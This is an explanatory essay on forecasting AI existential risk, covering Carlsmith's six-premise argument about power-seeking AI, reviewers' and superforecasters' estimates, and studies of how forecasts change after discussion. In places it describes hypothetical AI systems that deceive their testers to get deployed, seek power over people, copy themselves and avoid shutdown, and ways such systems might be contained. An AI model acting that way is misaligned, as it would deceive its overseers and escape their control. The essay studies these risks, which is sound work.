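Greenblatt accepts the wide range but still thinks most people should focus on early dates. Besides the arguments that Multiplier borrows from him, he argues that early scenarios are riskier, so there is more risk to remove, and that people reason better about situations close to their own. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early. His probabilities are also higher, including 50% for the full automation of AI research within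 five years.

We can estimate how much of Ord and Greenblatt's disagreement comes from the dates and how much from leverage. Suppose a quick project does 1 unit of good whenever AI arrives, and a slow one does nothing if AI arrives within five years and *k* units if it arrives later. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the slow project is better if 0.8*k* is more than 1, or *k* is more than 1.25. With Greenblatt's 50%, *k* must be more than 2. If the quick project does three times as much good when AI arrives early, these thresholds rise to 1.75 and 4. The calculation doesn't account for the different milestones Ord and Greenblatt are forecasting.

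Leverage and dates matter about equally here, and each makes the other more important. Ord's case for slow projects can still hold with a multiplier of 3, because he thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. With Greenblatt's dates, the slow project would have to be four times as good, and fewer projects will be.

The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously is that much of the work should aim to improve the future given that humanity survives, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain about both.

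## Carlsmith's chain of six premises and its reviewers

Lifland derived his risk estimates very roughly from a few intuitions about alignment and coordination. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had released a much more explicit estimate in April 2021, one of the few on AI risk to be explained in such detail. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gives a probability and written reasons for each. Open Philanthropy then asked outside reviewers for their own numbers on the same premises and published the answers of the twelve who agreed.

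### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand reasonably accurately what they could do by gaining power over people.

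Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column multiplies them together step by step.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
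| High-impact failures: some systems in use do seek such power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He explained why each premise might fail. Incentives to build planning systems might be weak because collections of specialised programs could do most of the tasks that seem to need a planner. He found the third premise the hardest to judge. He expected developers to struggle to control their systems' objectives, but thought that testing would catch many problems and that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system that deceives its testers must have objectives that favour being deployed later, and he wasn't sure how common such objectives would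 be.

For the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to give people warning and companies to want to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and thought less responsible developers would put pressure on the rest. He pointed out that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the disempowerment of everyone. He admitted he hadn't thought much about the sixth premise.

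Carlsmith asked readers to treat his estimates as tentative. The overall probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and then high values for every premise, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### The revision

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall risk estimate from 5% to above 10%. He explained why in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay written after GPT-4's release. He had given APS systems a 65% chance of existing by 2070, so his original estimate implied about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if they did exist. When he imagined facing machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than those odds warranted.

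This argument treats a predicted feeling as evidence, and Carlsmith called it a judgment call. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today for that reason. Carlsmith trusted his future self more because he would know much more about AI by then.

He also checked his revision against a rule of probability. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Otherwise the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later would be higher than the one they hold now. In 2021 he should therefore have thought it unlikely that he would ever reach 10%, yet he reached it within about a year. He wondered whether he had seen enough worrying evidence in between to justify the increase, and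 acknowledged that the first number might just have been wrong.

The note gives only a new total, so readers can't tell which premises he changed. Raising the probability of alignment difficulty to 60% and of disempowerment to 55% would be enough, giving 10.6%, but many other combinations would also work.

The 2021 figures are also out of date. The AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A forecaster who agreed would put the first premise near 100%. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the total becomes 7.9%, or 9.9% if the second premise is also certain. He has since condensed the argument in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, written for an Oxford University Press essay collection, but he doesn't appear to have published a newer total in 2025 or 2026.

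### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy and Carlsmith collected the answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table covers the ten reviewers who followed his chain closely enough to compare. The "product" column shows each reviewer's answers multiplied together, and the last column shows the overall probability that reviewer gave, which they didn't have to calculate from the premises.

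| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
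| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a shorter chain of premises and put the probability at more than 77%. An anonymous academic computer scientist put it at less than 0.001%. The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 2.8%. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so the median doesn't represent any wider group of experts.

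The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, mainly because of his answer for alignment difficulty and, after that, his answer for disempowerment. Replacing Carlsmith's probability for alignment difficulty with Thorstad's 0.1%, and changing nothing else, lowers Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 0.01%. Doing the same with Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment lowers it to 0.06%. The computer scientist's total is low mainly because of the answers for the last two premises, far less than 1% for disempowerment and far less than 0.1% for catastrophe, though the answer for catastrophe may rest on a misreading of the premise. None of the other reviewers' totals depends so heavily on one or two premises. The lowest answers for timelines and for high-impact failures, both 10%, would each lower Carlsmith's total to 0.8%, and Kokotajlo's 95% for disempowerment would raise it to 12%.

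Two reviewers with the same total, or "p(doom)", can hold very different beliefs and so react differently to the same news. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, both gave 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that APS systems would exist by 2070. The engineer put that chance at 90% but thought the systems would probably never do a trillion dollars of damage. If such systems arrived tomorrow and neither reviewer changed any other number, Wallace's total would rise to 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

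### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, to assess the premises. Twenty-one of them reviewed the argument individually, then discussed the questions as a team, and the company took the median of their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares the results with his own.

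| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but their probabilities for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought people would probably build these systems and find them hard to align, but that humanity would then contain the damage.

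Their stated total is about five times the product of their medians, but this doesn't prove that any of them reasoned inconsistently. For example, three forecasters might assign probabilities to a two-step chain. The first gives 0.2 and 0.9, the second 0.9 and 0.2, and the third 0.2 and 0.2. The median for each step is 0.2, so the product of the medians is 0.04, but the median of the forecasters' own products is 0.18.

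Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk only somewhat. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his, and the written reviews hadn't moved him much. He was also unsure how much to defer to superforecasters on questions decades away, where they have less of a record. But he suspected that they might be better at weighing familiar considerations, a skill their written arguments would not show.

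### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo and Soares both worried that the method itself biases the estimate downward. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A person splits an outcome into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get an implausibly low probability. Carlsmith discussed three ways this can happen.

People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really come true. Suppose a disaster needs four safeguards to fail, and that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.9 in a careless world and 0.1 in a careful one. The chance that all four fail is

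0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328

A forecaster who considers each of the four safeguards separately will correctly give each a 0.5 chance of failing. But multiplying those chances gives 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, less than a fifth of the correct probability that all four fail, which is about 0.33. Each failure is evidence that the world is careless, so she should raise the second safeguard's chance of failing to 0.82 if the first fails, and the third's and fourth's to about 0.89 and 0.90 if all the earlier ones fail.

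People may also avoid giving probabilities close to 1, so that every extra step lowers the product. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95% and a cautious forecaster gives each 85%, the product falls from 74% to 38%. Similarly, adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises in Carlsmith's chain would raise his total from 5.1% to 12%.

Finally, the outcome can happen by a route that the chain leaves out. Someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one by accident. Carlsmith accepted that this made his product a lower bound, and said he would add a percentage point or two. The missing routes would then account for between a sixth and somewhat more than a quarter of the risk. In the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that the main missing routes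 made up no more than about half of the risk. If they did make up half, his total should have been about 10%.

Kokotajlo's answers give some idea of how large the effect can be for one person. His premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The gap could come from omitted routes, from steps he didn't fully condition on the earlier ones, or both. This gap is much smaller than the one between his 44% and Carlsmith's 5%, which comes entirely from their different answers to the same six questions.

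Soares added that Carlsmith had the structure backwards, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If humanity must pass four tests and has a 70% chance at each, its chance of survival is only 24%. In a chain like this, the same bias exaggerates the danger. Taylor and MacAskill's table has this form because it multiplies the conditions for a near-best future. If Taylor's estimates for 2035 were ten points too low in three rows (concentration of power, good-enough values, and reflection and aggregation), the value of that future should be 0.42 rather than 0.27.

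### The case for dividing the question

A direct guess has its own bias, because a vivid story about the future can feel likely when each event leads naturally to the next, even though every added event makes the whole story less probable. One forecaster in the discussion of the draft said that in geopolitics people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen, and to react too strongly to early signs, such as a border clash that might lead to war. Asking how likely each further step is, given the previous one, usually lowers their estimates, though he had never needed more than about four steps.

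Dividing the question into steps doesn't remove this bias if the story also makes the individual steps look too likely. Six steps that should each get 60% multiply to 4.7%, but if a good story raises each estimate to 70%, the result is 11.8%.

Carlsmith shared some of this doubt about his own argument. It seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such predictions generally turn out to be wrong. Most of the people he talked to about AI were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He said he had tried to allow for both points in his numbers.

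He replied to the objection that chains bias the answer by saying that a single guess can hide how many things have to happen, and that a flaw in one method doesn't make another method better. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, similarly argues that a decomposition may produce a low number because the method is biased or because the outcome really requires several separate things to go wrong. He would give some probability to each explanation, and was uneasy that people around him corrected for bias but ignored the other explanation.

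Carlsmith also checked his result by dividing the question differently. A version with three premises gave

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.6%

If the number of steps had been lowering his estimate, the shorter chain should have given a higher figure, but it gave a slightly lower one. He also reworded both versions in terms of the chance of avoiding each step, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He thought these checks did little to rule out bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. Asking people who had never seen the longer chain would have been a better test.

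Some readers still thought the answer was too low. One wrote that the world seemed to him to be heading for this catastrophe, and asked what evidence could persuade Carlsmith if the current evidence left him about 94% confident that it wouldn't happen. Another doubted that anyone had gained much insight from a six-step chain of probabilities. Carlsmith answered that he only wanted to state an existing argument precisely enough for people to disagree with parts of it. He predicted that those who rejected his total would also reject his probabilities for the premises. The two reviewers who complained of the fallacy did give much higher probabilities than his for the premises they answered.

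### The disputes behind the numbers

Because Carlsmith laid out his premises separately, reviewers could dispute individual steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Their longest disagreement was about what happens after such failures. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that rivals routinely keep badly behaved agents in check, as other countries do with China and governments do with Amazon. He added that a misaligned AI would face many other AI systems, and that if it got out of hand, the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips to it.

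Carlsmith replied that competition among the powerful doesn't protect those who can't compete. For example, people and institutions hold one another in check, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. He imagined powerful AI systems, each trying to get the most clicks for a different website, keeping one another in balance while humans fell behind them all. He also pointed out that training an AI uses far more computing power than running it, so cutting off the chip supply might not stop a system that already exists.

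This narrowed the dispute to whether people who can't build aligned APS systems could stay competitive by other means, such as controlling chips or using simpler AI to defend against hacking. Carlsmith thought these measures would be a temporary fix at best. Aschenbrenner was more confident, but he said his estimate could change substantially with research on whether many AI systems might all deceive people over a long period, and whether a single system might suddenly leap ahead of the rest.

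Carlsmith gave the sixth premise 95%, Aschenbrenner 50% and the superforecasters 40%. Aschenbrenner thought that the systems that took over would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and possibly better ones. Carlsmith considered this premise largely a matter of ethics, which gave him another reason not to defer to the forecasters. The premise also affects Taylor and MacAskill's model, which assigns a value of 0 to every future after a takeover. If the superforecasters are right, most such futures would keep much of their potential value, and preventing a takeover is less valuable than the model implies.

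Other researchers have used the chain to organise evidence without multiplying probabilities. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises one by one.

In his review, Thorstad asked for a stronger argument for the step he found least convincing, instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He later told Carlsmith that even 0.00002% was too high an estimate of the risk, and that he wasn't convinced it made sense to estimate the risk at all. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none supports a version strong enough for the argument to work.

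## How forecasts change after discussion: tournaments, paired debates and Delphi rounds

Carlsmith's reviewers gave widely different estimates after reading the same argument. Other researchers have tried to narrow such differences by having people argue for weeks or months, with prizes, moderators or several rounds of feedback.

A forecaster who says 25% before a discussion and 20% after it may have changed her answer for any of three reasons. She may have new information, such as a fact or argument she hadn't considered. She may understand the question better. For example, she may have been giving the probability of any AI takeover, then learned that a takeover counts only if it kills nearly everyone. If she thinks one takeover in five would leave most people alive, her answer falls from 25% to 20%, even though her expectations about the future haven't changed. Or she may have felt social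 pressure and moved towards the others because she didn't want to be the only person with such a high number.

An expert may revise her forecast after discussion, but only new information changes what she expects to happen. Clarifying the question makes her answer easier to compare with other people's, and social pressure makes a group look more certain than its members are.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

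The Forecasting Research Institute, which develops and tests forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts in fields relevant to existential risk, such as AI and biology. They competed in teams and went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

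An accuracy prize doesn't work for a question about 2100, so for such questions the organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. This scoring gives participants a reason to find out what others believe and why, but a whole group can score well and still be wrong.

These were the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe meant the deaths of about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity.

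| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough probability that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These estimates are rough because the medians in the two rows may come from different people. But they suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, and much less about whether everyone else would then die too.

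Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much during months of argument, even though they had worked together and had an incentive to be persuasive. The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for extinction from other causes, including nuclear war and disease, but the difference was largest for AI.

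Readers and participants offered several explanations. Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and extinction, and had too little time to absorb them because they had so many other questions to consider. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he had been unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought recent AI was mostly hype. Damien Laird reported that teams wrote fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on.

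If these explanations are right, the groups should come closer together when they have more time, better-informed opponents and fewer questions to answer.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The organisers recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

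The study's definition of existential catastrophe covered only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous but powerless would not count, though it would in Taylor and MacAskill's model.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group. On the calls, the two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle their dispute. Moderators guided most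 of the calls.

The table shows each group's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Nearly all of the change came from a fall in the concerned group's median. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so whether they became more worried depends on the average used. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another changed a number only to correct a typing error.

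Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but most of the reasons they gave had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI's recent release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, which alone lowered the group's mean by 2.7 points, more than half of the total fall of 4.6 points.

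A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that doesn't meet the study's definition of one, a change that at least partly reflects how they understood the question. The sixth gave no reason. The three who cited the public response might have lowered their forecasts just as much if they had spent the two months reading the news instead.

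The participants seemed to understand one another. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side had given for itself. For example, both groups listed the sceptical arguments that killing every human is very hard and that extinction requires many separate things to go wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. They add that deeper understanding might take longer. Three of the eleven concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

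### Questions that would change their minds

The organisers also asked participants to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe the most, after allowing for how likely each answer is. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour each.

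For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the risk each person must assign to a "no":

risk if no = [risk now − P(yes) × risk if yes] / [1 − P(yes)]

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she lowers her forecast to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she raises it to (25 − 0.20 × 6.2)/0.80 = 29.7%. At least half of the people in each group had a question about as informative as this one. The organisers rate such a question at 5–10% of the value of being told outright whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

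One of the best questions for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such system. For a typical pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, a reduction of about 5%.

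Two people can expect the answer to a question to bring their forecasts closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 50% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities. She would move to 35% if they did and 15% if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and the chance that evaluators will find the abilities at 10%. He would move to 5.5% if they did and 0.5% if they didn't.

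Neither expects their own forecast to change on average. But if she is right that the finding has a 50% chance, his forecast will rise to an average of 3%, and the gap will shrink from 24 points to 22. If he is right that it has a 10% chance, hers will fall to an average of 17%, and the gap will shrink to 16. If they had agreed on the probability of the finding, the expected gap would have been at least 24 points, however strongly each reacted to the result.

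It was hard to find questions that mattered to both groups. The concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment research, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and about AI systems that seek power and do harm. Popular topics such as the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes for both groups.

For each group, one very informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People may intend to go along with their friends. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that, if people they trust changed their minds, they would see this as a sign that surprising evidence had appeared, but the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

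No question for 2030 explained more than about a tenth of the disagreement, possibly for several reasons. Seventy years of the forecast period would remain after 2030, and the participants may have missed the best questions. A sceptic at 0.1% also can't expect a large rise in her forecast to be likely. If her forecasts are consistent, she can give at most a 10% chance that she will later reach 1%. People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If an AI "resists being shut down", a worried person may picture it defeating a government, while a sceptic may picture a program that technically meets the definition.

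### A different question brought them closer

Both groups thought AI was likely to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They differed on what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

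The organisers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the human population because of misaligned AI, and very low human wellbeing. The concerned group's median was 40%, 1.3 times the sceptics' median of 30%. On the narrow question about 2100, the concerned group's final median had been 167 times the sceptics'.

Changing the question therefore brought the groups far closer together than eight weeks of argument did. This took no persuasion, because the sceptics had always thought that AI might eventually do great harm, though someone who saw only their 0.12% forecast might have guessed that they thought AI was safe. Several objected to being called unconcerned, and one said that sceptics would consider a 1% risk high.

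The time limit doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The organisers asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the groups still disagreed greatly about this century, even when the question counted catastrophes that left a few billion survivors.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of this to broader views about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. People who disagree about how much weight such arguments deserve can't easily settle that by arguing about AI.

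### Three rounds with 272 experts

In a Delphi study, participants never meet, and they see one another's answers and reasons without names attached. Anonymity protects them from pressure by famous or forceful colleagues, and they may discover from the written reasons that they have read a question differently from everyone else.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

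For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, other experts' comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments.

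These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, where 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance of catastrophic harm, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
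| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Catastrophic" has a much weaker meaning here than in the tournament, since an outcome qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The 21.5% estimate is therefore compatible with the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasting tournaments, which use stricter definitions, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

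The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. If the categories mostly described the same few disasters, the probability might be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. The panel didn't estimate a combined probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high one, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

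The average severity of every risk was lower in the second scenario, but the scenario's description was deliberately short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore reflects what this panel hopes sensible measures in general would achieve, and it cannot be used to estimate the effect of a particular law.

The main results give only one set of figures, with no comparison between the first and last rounds, so they don't show how much the feedback changed anyone's mind. Comparing the rounds could also be misleading, because only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. If people with unusual views were more likely to drop out, the panel would appear to converge even if nobody had revised an answer. To save time, the survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers in later rounds, so an unchanged answer could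 mean that the expert still agreed with it or hadn't reconsidered it.

The experts' comments do show them working out what the questions meant. One noticed that others were unsure how to measure harm from AI that performs worse for some groups, and gave a medical example. Doctors use a formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and some versions overestimate it for certain patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. An expert could count all of those deaths, or compare them with the deaths under the best realistic alternative, which might be a blood test that the same patients can't afford. Two experts who agree on every medical fact could therefore rate the severity very differently.

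Feedback couldn't fix the question about harm to AI systems themselves, one of the 24 risks. The severity scale measured only harm to people, institutions and the environment, and the experts interpreted the question in different ways. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts.

Experts disagreed most about severity at the extremes, where they differed sharply on how likely catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method only exposes. The institute's experience in 2023 gives little reason to expect it to resolve disagreements about extinction by 2100, though it may work better for harms that people can observe within five years.

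### The IDEA protocol

Some recent work on AI risk uses a method that combines private answers with open discussion. The initials of the IDEA protocol stand for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's answers without names, then compare evidence and definitions with the help of a facilitator.
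3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second set of answers with a formula.

Because of the last step, the experts never have to negotiate a shared number, so anyone who remains unconvinced can say so without making the others compromise.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a criminal gang with an AI assistant can break into a company's network. They answer 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 70%, which averages 26%. In discussion, they discover that the fifth expert assumed the gang could try as often as it liked, while the others assumed a single attempt. She changes her answer to 20%, and the average falls to 16%. This is a better answer to the question the organisers meant to ask, although the group has learned nothing about gangs or AI. The average would have fallen by just as much if she had changed her answer only because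 70% looked foolish beside the others.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to estimate damage from cyberattacks. Its model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. With 100 attackers, five attempts each, a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage would be $15 million a year.

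Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate that increase because there is little data from which to calculate it. They first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, then ask the experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on a test of hacking skill. Each expert gives a range, so a computer can draw thousands of random values from those ranges and multiply them to produce a spread of possible damages. An earlier study involving Murray used the same protocol to translate scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, into risk estimates.

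These questions suit the method better than extinction by 2100 does, because they concern small steps and computer security experts have seen many real attacks. Murray and colleagues hope to extend the approach to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, where experts have far less experience. They are also trying out language models as extra estimators because so few people know both AI and the relevant field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to more complex models, which need many more of them.

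### Telling the causes of revision apart

The adversarial collaboration is the most informative of these designs about why people revised their forecasts, because it followed anonymised individuals and recorded their reasons. The concerned group's median fell by five points, and the recorded reasons show that much of this change came from news outside the project. The medians alone would have suggested that the sceptics had persuaded them. Taylor and MacAskill explained why they changed their minds but gave no earlier numbers.

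People's own explanations are still weak evidence, since few would admit to lowering a forecast to fit in, and some may not know that they did. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who made forecasts in April and again in May without discussion, so it couldn't directly measure how much the news about GPT-4 affected forecasts.

A Delphi study hides who said what, which reduces social pressure but can't remove it. An expert who sees on a chart that her answer is far from the others may move towards the middle because she suspects she has missed something, or because she is uncomfortable being an outlier. The organisers can't tell which from her revised answer alone.

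An experiment could separate the causes by randomly assigning forecasters to four groups and asking them all to forecast again two months later. In between, the first group would get nothing, the second a fuller definition of the question, the third that definition and other people's arguments, and the fourth all of that plus other people's numbers. If every group started at an average of 25% and the groups finished at 22%, 20%, 19% and 15%, then news and further thought would account for three points of the drop, the clearer definition for two, the arguments for one and the numbers for four.

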